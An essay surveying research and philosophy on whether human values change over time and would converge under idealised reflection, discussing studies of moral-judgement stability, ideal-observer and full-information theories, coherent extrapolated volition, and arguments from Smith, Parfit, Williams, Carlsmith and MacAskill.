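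Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their places relative to one another, while mean-level stability is the degree to which the group's average stays the same. Suppose three people rate the importance of security at 2, 3 and 4 when they are twenty, and at 4, 5 and 6 when they are forty. Their rank order is perfectly stable, and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 1, although each person's rating has risen by two points. If their ratings had instead gone from 2, 3 and 4 to 4, 3 and 2, the average would be the same, but the first and third people would have swapped places. Individuals can therefore change a lot even when the correlation is high or the average is steady.

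Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley (2016) followed several thousand New Zealand adults for three years and found that their values were fairly stable in rank order. The average importance people give to each value may shift more over longer periods. Older people tend to give more weight to security and tradition, and less to excitement, than younger people do. But comparing age groups at one time can't show whether people change as they age or earlier generations always differed.

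Such ratings mostly detect changes of priority, because everyone rates the same list of values each time. The convert's answers might differ only in rating tradition a 6 instead of a 3. The ratings also don't remove the effects of belief and circumstance. If a new mother rates security higher, her son may have changed her priorities, or she may just have more to keep safe.

People also seem to expect less change in themselves than they remember. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more past change than people ten years younger predicted for themselves. In a smaller study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite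 band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform today. The researchers called this pattern the end-of-history illusion, because people of all ages seem to think they have recently become the person they will remain.

People who predict little change in their values may not be under an illusion. Suppose a woman expects her rating of security to move by one point over ten years but doesn't know in which direction. Her best guess is her present rating, so she will seem to predict no change even though she is sure there will be some. Reports about the past also depend on memory, and people may exaggerate how different they used to be. For personality, the researchers compared reported change with change in a separate group that other researchers had followed for about ten years, and the amounts were similar, but they had no such check for values.

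### Moral judgements from one week to the next

Changes over a few days are easier to study. *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), a blog post about one such study, notes that people seem to expect moral judgements, unlike tastes, to be stable. The study itself, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), asked people about the same trolley-style dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. Between 8 and 20 per cent of participants changed their answer about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others.

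The answers were about as stable as those in other studies of moral judgement, even though the dilemmas are meant to be hard and might have produced unusually unstable answers. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, also found that the switches couldn't easily be explained by people changing their minds for a reason.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. In the larger of two studies, participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in varying order. The analysis covered the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

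A person's stability on a pair is the share of her answers that went to the patient she chose more often. It can't fall below 50 per cent, and someone who tossed a coin all 20 times would average about 59 per cent. Stability was above 99 per cent on the three pairs that nearly everyone judged the same way, and between 86 and 88 per cent on the three that divided people. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

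This instability looks more like a result of difficult choices than of changing values. Participants were less stable when the weights they gave to patients' features in other questions implied that the two patients were about equally deserving. They also took longer when they answered against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 for one pair. Someone who finds two patients almost equally deserving can choose differently on different days even if their values stay the same.

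*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a later study with more participants, looked for changes in how 404 people made decisions over three to five sessions of similar questions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight they gave each feature of the patients. Models from sessions further apart tended to agree less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

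Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have been getting tired, or they might have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues concede that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, and suggest asking people for their reasons. Interviews can help with this. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of kidney decisions, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while reasoning about it. One came to treat the hours a patient could work each week as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. This person had probably cared about quality of life already and only found a new way to estimate it.

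None of this rules out slower changes. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions over a couple of weeks, and few people change their basic values in that time. The kidney studies are better evidence about how precisely people weigh their values than about how long they keep them.

### A fixed rule behind the changes

Someone who accepts that values change can still claim that something deeper stays fixed. Perhaps each person has a rule f that takes her present values and her latest experience and produces her next set of values:

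next values = f(present values, experience)

On this view, the man at the opera has the same f at thirty and thirty-five, and only the inputs have changed.

There may well be such a rule. If what people come to value depends in a lawlike way on their brains and surroundings, the laws of nature are such a rule. But values can change even if the rule is fixed. Identical twins with the same f could end up with one caring about opera and the other about jazz because they went to different concerts. And if someone's way of learning changes after a conversion or a brain injury, we can always describe a more complicated rule that covers the change, just as Stigler and Becker can always find another commodity.

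A rule that only describes how someone changes also doesn't distinguish good influences from bad ones. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that AI systems may change the values people later use to judge them. For instance, widespread use might gradually make people more willing to let AI systems act on their own. The rule f covers this change as well as one that comes from honest argument, so a person who objects to the first and welcomes the second is relying on something more than f.

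She is relying on a meta-preference, such as a wish to change her values only for good reasons. She cares about this, unlike f, and it could rule out some changes, but it can itself change. A convert may once have wanted to be moved only by evidence and now want to be moved by scripture. We could look for a still higher preference that approved of this switch, but she may never have had one. Anna's wish not to want cigarettes is more recent than her liking for them. At twenty-five, when she liked being a smoker, she had no such wish.

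## What it would mean for values to converge on reflection

A religious convert reflecting on his life might end up with different values depending on whether he used the standards of evidence or those of scripture. People who say that human values converge think such differences would disappear if everyone reflected long enough and well enough. Whether that is plausible depends on what counts as reflecting well and on how much agreement they expect.

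### Four forms of convergence

At least four claims are called convergence. To tell them apart, let v(p, r) be the values that person p would reach by route r, where a route covers what she learns, in what order, and whom she talks to.

Individual convergence means that v(p, r) = v(p, s) for any two reasonable routes r and s. If it holds for Anna, she would reach the same view of her cigarettes whether she talked to her doctor or her brother first. Human convergence means that v(p, r) = v(q, s) for any two people p and q and any two reasonable routes r and s. Partial convergence means that at least some values are in v(p, r) for every person p and every reasonable route r. Rational convergence extends human convergence to any being that can reason, including any that evolved on another planet.

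| Claim | What it says | Which of the others follow |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Each person reaches the same values by every reasonable route | None |
| Partial | All people agree on some matters, whatever their route | None |
| Human | All people reach the same values by every reasonable route | Individual and partial |
| Rational | Every rational being reaches the same values | Individual, partial and human |

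The last row assumes that people can reason well enough to count as rational beings. Individual convergence doesn't imply human convergence, because Anna might give up smoking on every route and her brother on none.

A weaker version of human convergence says that everyone would agree if everyone took the same route. Perhaps thirty years in one monastery would give all of us the same values. But thirty years in a different monastery might give all of us a different set, so this version doesn't imply individual convergence. The agreement might also be due more to the monastery than to us.

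"The same values" is ambiguous too. Two fathers who each want their own daughter to get the last place at a school have the same values in the sense that each cares most about his own child. In another sense their values conflict, because they can't both get what they want. People's values could converge completely in the first sense and still conflict in the second.

Agreement on rules may also hide different values. An island of monks and an island of traders would probably both forbid theft, but the monks would want the rule so they could pray in peace, and the traders so they could trade in peace.

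### Ideal observers, informed desires and ideal advisers

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for instance by approving. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no personal stake or attachment, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth did not include moral knowledge because it would have made his definition circular.

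Firth's definition requires the observers to agree. Under Firth's definition, if one would approve of a lie that spares a friend's feelings and another would disapprove, the lie is neither right nor wrong. Knowledge and impartiality remove many grounds for disagreement, but observers who are otherwise normal can still disagree because some are sterner or more indulgent than others. The philosopher Thomas Carson concluded that if ideal observers would agree on only some moral questions, those questions would still have objectively correct answers, but the rest would not.

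Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, accepts a version of Carson's view but objects that Firth's observer is too unlike a human, so we can't easily tell how it would react or why its reactions should bind us. Ben-Moshe prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, a well-informed and unbiased bystander whom people learn to imagine by seeing themselves as others see them. Smith noticed that the same spending would look miserly in a Polish nobleman and extravagant in a citizen of Amsterdam. Ben-Moshe lets such local standards vary within general limits, such as prohibitions on slavery and genocide.

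Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) asks instead which of a person's desires would survive what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at the right moments, while nobody praises, blames or persuades her. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process. A man who has feared dogs since one bit him in childhood might keep picturing how rarely dogs bite. If his fear fades, it was irrational in Brandt's sense.

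Brandt's therapy uses only the information available at the time, so a desire to smoke that would be irrational today could have been rational in 1920. Vividly imagining something can also change a person's desires without correcting a mistake. A woman who pictures a plane crash in detail whenever she books a flight may stop wanting to visit her sister abroad, even though she already knew the risk. And two people with different histories could have different desires after the therapy, so Brandt's account doesn't guarantee convergence.

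A fully informed person's own wants may also be useless as a guide for the person she advises. crazy88, writing with Luke Muehlhauser on LessWrong, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up the times. Her fully informed self already knows the times, so she doesn't want to look them up. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by asking what the informed self would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and wants milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

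Lonnie-Plus's advice applies only to Lonnie. Norlin (1995), reviewing work by the philosopher Connie Rosati, points out that people tend to confuse full information with a viewpoint from which things look the same to everyone. Anna's adviser could tell her to quit while her brother's adviser tells him to carry on, even though both advisers know everything.

Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that someone has a reason to do something in her circumstances if and only if all fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances. Fully rational people, on his account, have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and have made their desires as coherent and unified as they can.

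A person's tastes are part of her circumstances. If she likes wine and her friend likes beer, they can have reasons to go to different bars, because everyone might agree that people should drink what they enjoy. But if her circumstances also included everything she values for its own sake, fully rational people could agree that collectors should collect and conquerors should conquer without sharing any values of their own. Smith's view requires them to agree about which of these things are worth wanting.

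### Whether one adviser can take in every life

An adviser like Lonnie-Plus can easily compare milk with water, but comparing whole lives is harder. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. His main argument, as crazy88 and Muehlhauser present it, is roughly this.

1. To say what is best for a person, her adviser has to compare all the lives she could lead.
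2. Some lives can be judged only by someone who has experienced them.
3. Experiencing one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias.
4. So the adviser can't live them one after another and remember each as she goes.
5. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end, she will judge each life from a standpoint very different from the one she had while living it.
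6. So she may have no standpoint from which she can compare them all fairly.

If a woman grows up in a remote convent and never learns that she could have lived differently, her ignorance is part of what her life is like. An adviser who remembers both that life and running a nightclub can recall the prayers and the garden, but she can no longer see them as the only life there is.

Sobel also objects that a person's informed self at thirty and at sixty might give different advice, and that it would be arbitrary to listen to only one of them. He adds that the informed self might go mad from recovering the memories of so many lives at once. Or, having got used to perfection, she might see the real person as we might see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and think that person would be better off dead.

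Rosati's objections, which Norlin summarises, are about the adviser's character. An adviser to a tactless person must sympathise with that person's friends to understand how it feels to have one's faults pointed out. But a tactless person who lacks that sympathy may have no reason to care what the adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order it because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. The second objection is that an adviser who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness would be so changeable that she had no settled personality from which to prefer one. We can compare liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming someone else, but choosing between these two lives means choosing which feelings to develop.

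Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that the objections don't apply if the adviser need only know what the person herself is capable of knowing. This limit makes the adviser more believable, but it also weakens the case that different people's advisers would agree, because people differ in what they can know. Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati's worry about authority by counting a person's ideals among her present motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, a kind adviser shares an ideal she already has.

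Defenders can also reject the second step of Sobel's argument. A doctor who has never had chronic pain can know that it makes a life worse, and people compare careers well enough without trying them all. This reply works for crude comparisons but is less convincing for the convent and the nightclub, where much depends on how each life feels to the person living it.

Crazy88 and Muehlhauser discuss replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Many versions of the person, each developed from a different starting time or along a different path, would vote and trade with each other. No member would have to live every life, so the parliament avoids the problem with memory. It also gives an answer when the person's informed selves disagree. But no member could compare her life with all the others, and if most paths led to madness, a random selection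 of members could produce a mad majority.

A parliament of Anna's possible selves can reach a decision without converging. If 51 of them would have her quit and 49 would have her smoke, the vote settles what to advise, but it doesn't show that reflection would lead her to one set of values. We could instead say that when her informed selves disagree, neither life is better for her, just as neither job may be better for the violinist. That keeps the full-information account by giving up individual convergence for those lives.

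### Extrapolating everyone together

Yudkowsky defines coherent extrapolated volition as what humanity would collectively want if people all knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up farther together.

Fred's request for the wrong box shows why knowing more matters. To illustrate thinking faster, Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week of thought, he would find a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear, and he would prefer that.

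The condition that Fred be more the person he wished to be rules out his plan to kill Steve. Fred himself hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, and this hope would grow stronger even after he stopped believing in celestial beings. Yudkowsky therefore isn't simply imposing his own view that hatred is bad.

Growing up farther together means that the process works out what people would decide if they influenced one another as they developed, rather than what each would decide alone. The process might leave out kinds of influence they would not want it to include. Mutual influence makes agreement more likely, but some of that agreement could come from conformity. If Anna and her brother agree after another century of talking to each other, we still don't know whether they would have agreed if they had developed separately.

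Spread, muddle and distance indicate how far to trust each result. Fred's boxes are an example of short distance, because he would agree as soon as someone opened them. He would be muddled if he refused even to consider that box A might be empty and to discuss what should happen if it was, and was still indignant to find it empty.

Yudkowsky also imagines that Fred is a hunter-gatherer and someone asks him how to program an AI. Fred would need years of education to answer, and he might not recognise the person he would become, so the distance is large. Possible future Freds would write different programs, so there is also spread. But Fred can already give part of the answer, since he would not want anyone to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

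The proposal is to act only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, without much muddle or spread, and where no strong disagreement counters them. A strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent, so this isn't a majority vote. It also takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

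Where people's wishes don't agree, the AI is supposed to leave the options open. The proposal therefore assumes only partial convergence among people. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there is one grand moral theory for everyone. He also accepted that people might agree on something unpleasant, for example if 80 per cent of them would, on reflection, vote to exclude the other 20 per cent.

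If the process found no agreement anywhere, Yudkowsky wanted it to fail visibly and safely. Arbital treats such a result as a sign of a silly extrapolation method, because it is hard to believe that people wouldn't agree even on avoiding the paperclips. That seems fair for paperclips, but if programmers kept changing the method until it found agreement, the agreement might come from the method rather than from people's values. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts.

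Arbital also suggests that people could agree on the procedure while disagreeing about its result, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on an experiment to settle it. The scientists, however, agree that there is one mass to measure. Arbital considers it unlikely that everyone is asking the same moral question, so two people could accept the procedure as fair and still expect their extrapolated wishes to differ.

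### Agreement from facts and from a shared nature

The simplest argument for convergence starts from the observation that people who disagree about what to do often disagree about the facts.

1. Much disagreement about values depends on false beliefs about non-moral facts.
2. Idealised reflection removes false beliefs.
3. A disagreement that depends on a false belief ends when the belief goes.
4. So idealised reflection would end much disagreement about values.

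Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English captain of slave ships who later became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton answered people who thought the trade acceptable because they believed Africans had no family affection and sold their own children. He had lived among the people they were describing and had never heard of such a case. Anyone who had supported the trade only for this reason would have had to change their mind.

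But Newton had known many of the relevant facts while he was a captain. Ben-Moshe also attributes much of Newton's change to sympathy, and allows that his conversion to Christianity may have contributed. Newton appealed to sympathy too, writing that any tender mother looking at her own infant would pity the Africans. If facts change people's values only when they already care about the people the facts concern, the argument needs a further premise about what everyone cares about.

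Correcting errors can also end an agreement. Suppose two neighbours oppose a new prison, one because he wrongly thinks it will bring crime and the other because she thinks imprisonment is wrong. Once he learns that it won't bring crime, he drops his objection and they disagree. The argument gives good reason to expect more agreement than we see now, but its first premise covers only much of our disagreement, and human convergence would require it to cover all of it.

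The missing premise might come from human nature.

1. People share most of their basic motives, such as sympathy, attachment to family and aversion to pain.
2. Idealised reflection develops these motives and doesn't replace them.
3. Similar motives, developed in the same way, lead to similar values.
4. So people would reach similar values.

The first premise is plausible as a rough generalisation, though people also share greed, spite and loyalty to their own side. Yudkowsky suspects that most people in every culture wish they were better people, but he calls his evidence worthless because it is only intuition. The third premise is weaker, because people may weigh the same motives differently, and reflection could enlarge small differences as well as reduce them. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports convergence only among humans, since a species with different motives could reason equally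 well and value other things.

### What the concept of a reason requires

Michael Smith wanted an argument that would cover all rational beings. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, sets out the problem behind it. Moral judgements seem to be beliefs about objective facts, and they seem to motivate people, but beliefs alone don't seem to motivate anyone. Smith's solution is to treat moral judgements as beliefs about what fully rational people would want. Someone who believes she would want to keep her promise if she were fully rational, but has no desire to keep it, is failing by her own standard. Her belief can also be objectively true, provided all fully rational people would want the same thing. Smith argues in three steps that they would.

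1. If someone has a reason to do something, then all fully rational people would want it done in her circumstances.
2. People do have reasons to do things.
3. So all fully rational people would want the same things done in those circumstances.

Smith supports the first premise by pointing to how people argue. When one person says there is a reason to help strangers and another denies it, they seem to contradict each other. If each meant only "a reason relative to my own desires", both could be right and they would not be disagreeing.

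Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, thinks Smith justifies neither the claim that reasons require convergence nor the claim that we can have "some confidence" that convergence would occur. The way people argue is weak support for the first claim, since people could talk as if reasons were the same for everyone and be mistaken. They could also be arguing about what would suit them both. If reasons do require convergence, we still can't tell from the argument whether to accept convergence or to give up the second premise and say that nobody has reasons of this kind. Smith himself accepted that there would be no such reasons without convergence.

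Smith supported the second claim largely with the record of moral argument, which has settled some bitterly disputed questions, such as slavery. That record gives some support to partial convergence among people who argue with each other, but little to convergence among all rational beings. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, is pessimistic that all agents would come to have the same desires. He concludes that if people have reasons at all, we should doubt either Smith's account of what reasons are or his insistence that they are the same for everyone.

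*Moral requirements are still not rational requirements* (Noordhof, 1999) disputes another of Smith's arguments. Smith held that moral requirements apply to rational agents as such, and that we expect people to do what morality requires, so being rational must be enough to justify this expectation. But "expect" can mean predict or demand. A teacher expects her pupils to do their homework even when she is fairly sure half of them won't. If we only demand that people act morally, a rational person might not want to.

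In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that his earlier book wrongly explained what makes desires for things for their own sake open to rational criticism. He looks for a better explanation in what it is to be an agent. In work from the 2010s, he had argued that an ideal agent must be able to learn about the world and act on its desires, and that it would therefore want to help itself and others use these abilities, and not to interfere with their use. If so, any rational being would share at least these desires. An agent has an obvious reason to protect its own abilities, but a ruthless agent could apparently use them very well without caring about anyone else's.

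### Parfit's convergence claim

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that some things matter whatever anyone wants. His Convergence Claim, in *On What Matters* (2011), is that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood and carefully reflected on the arguments, and were free from distorting influences. One argument for this claim assumes that there are truths about what matters and that people can recognise them by thinking carefully. People who reason well about arithmetic agree for a similar reason.

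Parfit also saw that if people would still disagree deeply under these conditions, it would be hard to maintain that anyone can recognise such truths. He therefore tried to show that the disagreement is smaller than it looks. He attributed some of it to self-interest or to religious and other non-moral beliefs, and argued that some concerns borderline cases that may have no definite answer. He also argued that the best versions of three rival traditions lead to the same principles. One tradition bases morality on Kant's principles, another on agreements nobody could reasonably reject, and the third on good consequences.

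That last result is about theories that Parfit had revised, and defenders of each tradition might reject the revisions. We also need a way to identify "distorting influences" that doesn't depend on whether people agree. Self-interest meets this requirement, because we can check whether a landlord's view of rent control changes when he sells his houses. But if the only sign that someone's judgement is distorted is that she disagrees with everyone else, the claim that undistorted judgements would converge can't be false.

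Parfit's claim is about beliefs, and even if it is true, values would converge only if people came to care about what they believed to matter. Two people might agree that a stranger's pain matters as much as their own, yet only one of them might do anything to prevent it. Michael Smith would say that the one who does nothing is not fully rational. Someone who doubts this could accept Parfit's claim and still expect the two people to keep valuing different things.

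Agreement alone also wouldn't show that Parfit is right about moral truth. The philosopher David Enoch compares idealised reflection with looking after a watch. We keep the battery charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If values are likewise independent of what we think, agreement among careful people is some evidence that they have found the truth. But if value is only what people would want on reflection, there is no independent truth for them to find, and they may agree only because their minds are similar.

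## Arguments that reflection would not bring agreement

If people would agree after reflection only because their minds are similar, their agreement depends on how similar they are and on how reflection changes the remaining differences.

### Different starting points

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from her present motives. Deliberation can correct a false belief, such as a man's belief that the petrol he is about to drink is gin, and vivid imagination can awaken new motives. Kant, by contrast, thought that knowing an act to be right gives a person a reason to do it regardless of what she wants, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) explains.

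Williams took an example from a story by Henry James, in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because the men of the family have always been soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If no amount of clear thinking, starting from what he cares about, would lead him to enlist, Williams would say that he has no reason to enlist, however strongly his family feel about it.

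This suggests an argument against convergence.

1. Reflection can change a person's values only by working on motives she already has.
2. People start with different motives.
3. Sound reasoning doesn't guarantee that different motives lead to the same values.
4. So people who reflect soundly may still end up with different values.

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and Sharon Street support the third premise with imaginary characters. Gibbard imagines a Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer, and whose beliefs and desires are perfectly coherent. Street uses Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pains and pleasures in the usual way, except when they fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational, but Street argues that such a man need not be making any mistake by his own standards.

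The second character, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, is harder to imagine than he first seems. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to Street, discusses a version in which his preferences change at midnight, so that he wakes up on Tuesday regretting the operation he has booked. His Monday and Tuesday preferences then conflict, which makes him a poor example of coherence. If he instead stays indifferent all through Tuesday, it is unclear in what sense he is in agony, since wanting the agony to stop is a large part of it. Caligula's case avoids this problem because he wants other people to suffer, and they do want their suffering to stop.

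Moral realists, who think that some things matter whatever anyone wants, can accept that Caligula is consistent and still say he is wrong. Parfit held, for example, that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony whether or not they care about it. A realist might add that Caligula would see his mistake if he reflected properly. But if reflecting properly includes reaching the right answer, everyone who reflects properly agrees by definition. If it doesn't, Caligula might be mistaken and never change his mind, so moral truths could exist without reflection leading everyone to accept them.

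The argument is strong against the claim that all rational beings would agree, but much weaker against the claim that all humans would. Actual cruel people aren't perfectly consistent, and they usually care about something else, such as their own children, that could lead them to change their values on reflection. To show that humans would disagree, we need some reason to think that ordinary differences in values would survive reflection, not just extraordinary ones.

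### Which procedure counts as ideal

On one view, what is valuable for someone is whatever she would value after an ideal process of reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks how we could tell which process is ideal, a problem that arises even for one person.

Human values are like a tangle of wants, beliefs and habits, which reflection is supposed to turn into something consistent. We can't choose a process of reflection by checking that it preserves a person's true values, because its result is supposed to tell us what those values are. That check would work for Clippy, a robot Carlsmith imagines whose programmers have entered the goal of maximising paperclips, because we could make Clippy cleverer and better informed and see whether the goal stayed the same.

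Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. If she reads it, she will say that it opened her eyes, and if she doesn't, she may say that it would have brainwashed her. It isn't obvious whether her ideal reflection should include the book. A rule against any influence that would have worked whatever its message was would exclude too much, because most people love their home town and would have loved a different one if they had grown up there, and we don't usually call that brainwashing. The rule might also allow the novel, if it persuades people only because of what is in it.

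Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a process. One is to look for a standard that doesn't depend on anybody's attitudes, such as having full information. But a being with full information would be very unlike him. He pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines, and who can't explain its appeal to anyone with an ordinary brain. In the thought experiment, Carlsmith can create either that world or one full of happy puppies, and he doesn't know whether his galactic self has seen something precious or gone mad. Full information also doesn't determine how much weight to give simple principles when they clash with intuitions about particular cases.

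Another way to choose a process of reflection is to use whichever one the person now favours. But she may be torn about that too, or she could be mistaken. Some people would favour a process that locked in their present beliefs before they could find out that those beliefs were false. The remaining option is to ask which process she would favour after ideal reflection, but this is circular, like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to hold a vote using the best one. Many processes would also lead people to endorse the process they had been through. Someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips could look back on the brainwashing as the moment he learned what matters.

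So the choice of a process already expresses values. This matters because every definition of convergence refers to reasonable routes of reflection. If an altruist and an egoist disagree about whether reading the novel is a reasonable part of reflection, they also disagree about what would count as evidence that their values converge.

A defender of convergence can hope that the choice of process doesn't matter much because every plausible process leads to roughly the same place. Carlsmith thinks this may be partly true. His plausible idealised selves may disagree about much else, but none of them wants to spend everything on eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. He also warns against demanding too much precision, since some people are bald even though there is no exact number of hairs at which baldness begins.

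The argument therefore shows that if different processes led to different values, the facts about a person might not determine which result is really hers. It doesn't show that the processes would lead to different values. Carlsmith thinks that if they did, she would have to choose, and that she could reject even a result that every process produced. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith's answer was that the friend doesn't have to obey that idealised self.

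### Values lost along the way

Even when everyone accepts the same process of reflection, its result may depend on the order of events. Carlsmith describes a man who meets a woman, moves to Delaware with her, reads the Stoics because she loves them and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else first, he might have come to care about different things. An ideal process would eventually show him the same books either way, but by then he might read them differently.

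Armstrong explains in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* how an early accident could become permanent. A person trying to make her morality consistent stops when she no longer wants to change anything. This stopping rule doesn't require her to keep the values she began with, so she can satisfy it by losing some of them.

His example is someone who believes in individual freedom and in preserving human cultures. Suppose she considers a small community that keeps its language alive by forbidding its children to attend outside schools. She will find it hard to respect both values. If she decides one afternoon that cultures don't matter in themselves, she is unlikely ever to take the value back, because she no longer has a conflict that would make her reconsider.

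A small calculation shows how this could undermine individual convergence. Suppose that in each year of reflection there is a 1 per cent chance that she drops one of the two values, each equally likely, and that she then keeps the other for good. After 100 years, the chance that she still has both is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The chance that she has lost freedom is about 32 per cent, and the chance that she has lost culture is the same. Two copies of her who started with the same values and reflected separately would therefore still agree with a probability of 0.37² + 0.32² + 0.32², or about a third. After 1,000 years, nearly every copy would have dropped one value, and two copies would agree about half the time.

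One commenter on Armstrong's post replied that a morality that has lost a value isn't consistent with the original one, so the woman has failed at her task. This seems right if her task was to stay faithful to what she cared about at the start. But people sometimes ought to give up a value, and we would need a way to tell those cases from hers. Another commenter suggested that reflection should never be allowed to make a person's morality simpler. That rule would protect her concern for cultures, but it would also stop a man who has separate moral rules for his own race from applying the same rules to everyone, since that would be simpler.

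Defenders of convergence can also point out that idealised reflection is free of error by definition. If someone dropped a value because she was tired, her reflection wasn't reasonable and doesn't count. This excludes many of Armstrong's cases, so his argument is most worrying for reflection that real people or machines might carry out. But people can also lose values without making an error. Two careful people could think about the community and its schools for years, make no mistake that either could identify, and still give up different values.

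### Ten metres and a hundred miles

People already agree about a good deal, but William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that this is not a sign that they would agree about the rest. Their essay for Forethought, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), is about how good the long-term future is likely to be. They ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to act on it.

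Almost everyone wants health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for nearly any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both campaign for a new hospital. But suppose everyone is healthy and technology can produce whatever life each of the two thinks best. The first might aim for unchanging bliss, in which people want almost nothing. The second would see very little value in such a life, because it has so few wants to satisfy.

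People also have practical reasons to adopt their neighbours' views. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressured it intensely. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their agreement with other Americans about marriage may be sincere, but it began as a way to avoid trouble, so it isn't evidence that independent reflection leads people to the same view.

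Their third point is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. They compare us to walkers who set out from the same spot. After 10 metres the walkers must still be close together, whatever directions they took, so we can infer little from their closeness about where they will be after 100 miles. Two walkers whose paths diverge by one degree are about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Two who walk in opposite directions are 20 metres apart after 10 metres and 200 miles apart after 100 miles.

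The walkers in this picture have no destination. If they could all see the same mountain and wanted to reach it, they might end up closer together than they started, and moral truth could be like that mountain. So the picture shows only that we can't infer much from how close people's values are now, not that their values would diverge. This weaker conclusion seems right.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are also cautious about drawing conclusions from past moral progress. They suggest that if China had industrialised first, modern values might have been less individualistic, and we would now regard those values as progress. Many groups won better treatment by protesting and organising on their own behalf. Chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do this, so the same process may not end wrongs against them.

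### With and without moral truth

Their main argument tries to show that convergence is unlikely whether or not there are moral truths.

1. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, the correct view will probably strike most people as strange, so many people won't be moved to act on it.
2. If there are no such truths, nothing pulls people who start in different places to exactly the same view.
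3. Most of the possible value of the future depends on getting the details right.
4. So in neither case should we expect most people to aim at a future that is nearly as good as possible.

On the first premise, philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive not to do it. If it does, people may avoid learning truths that would make demands on them, as they might avoid a lecture on how much they should give to charity. If it doesn't, they may accept the lecture's conclusion and still not give. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away only about 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return, so great wealth doesn't seem to make people altruistic.

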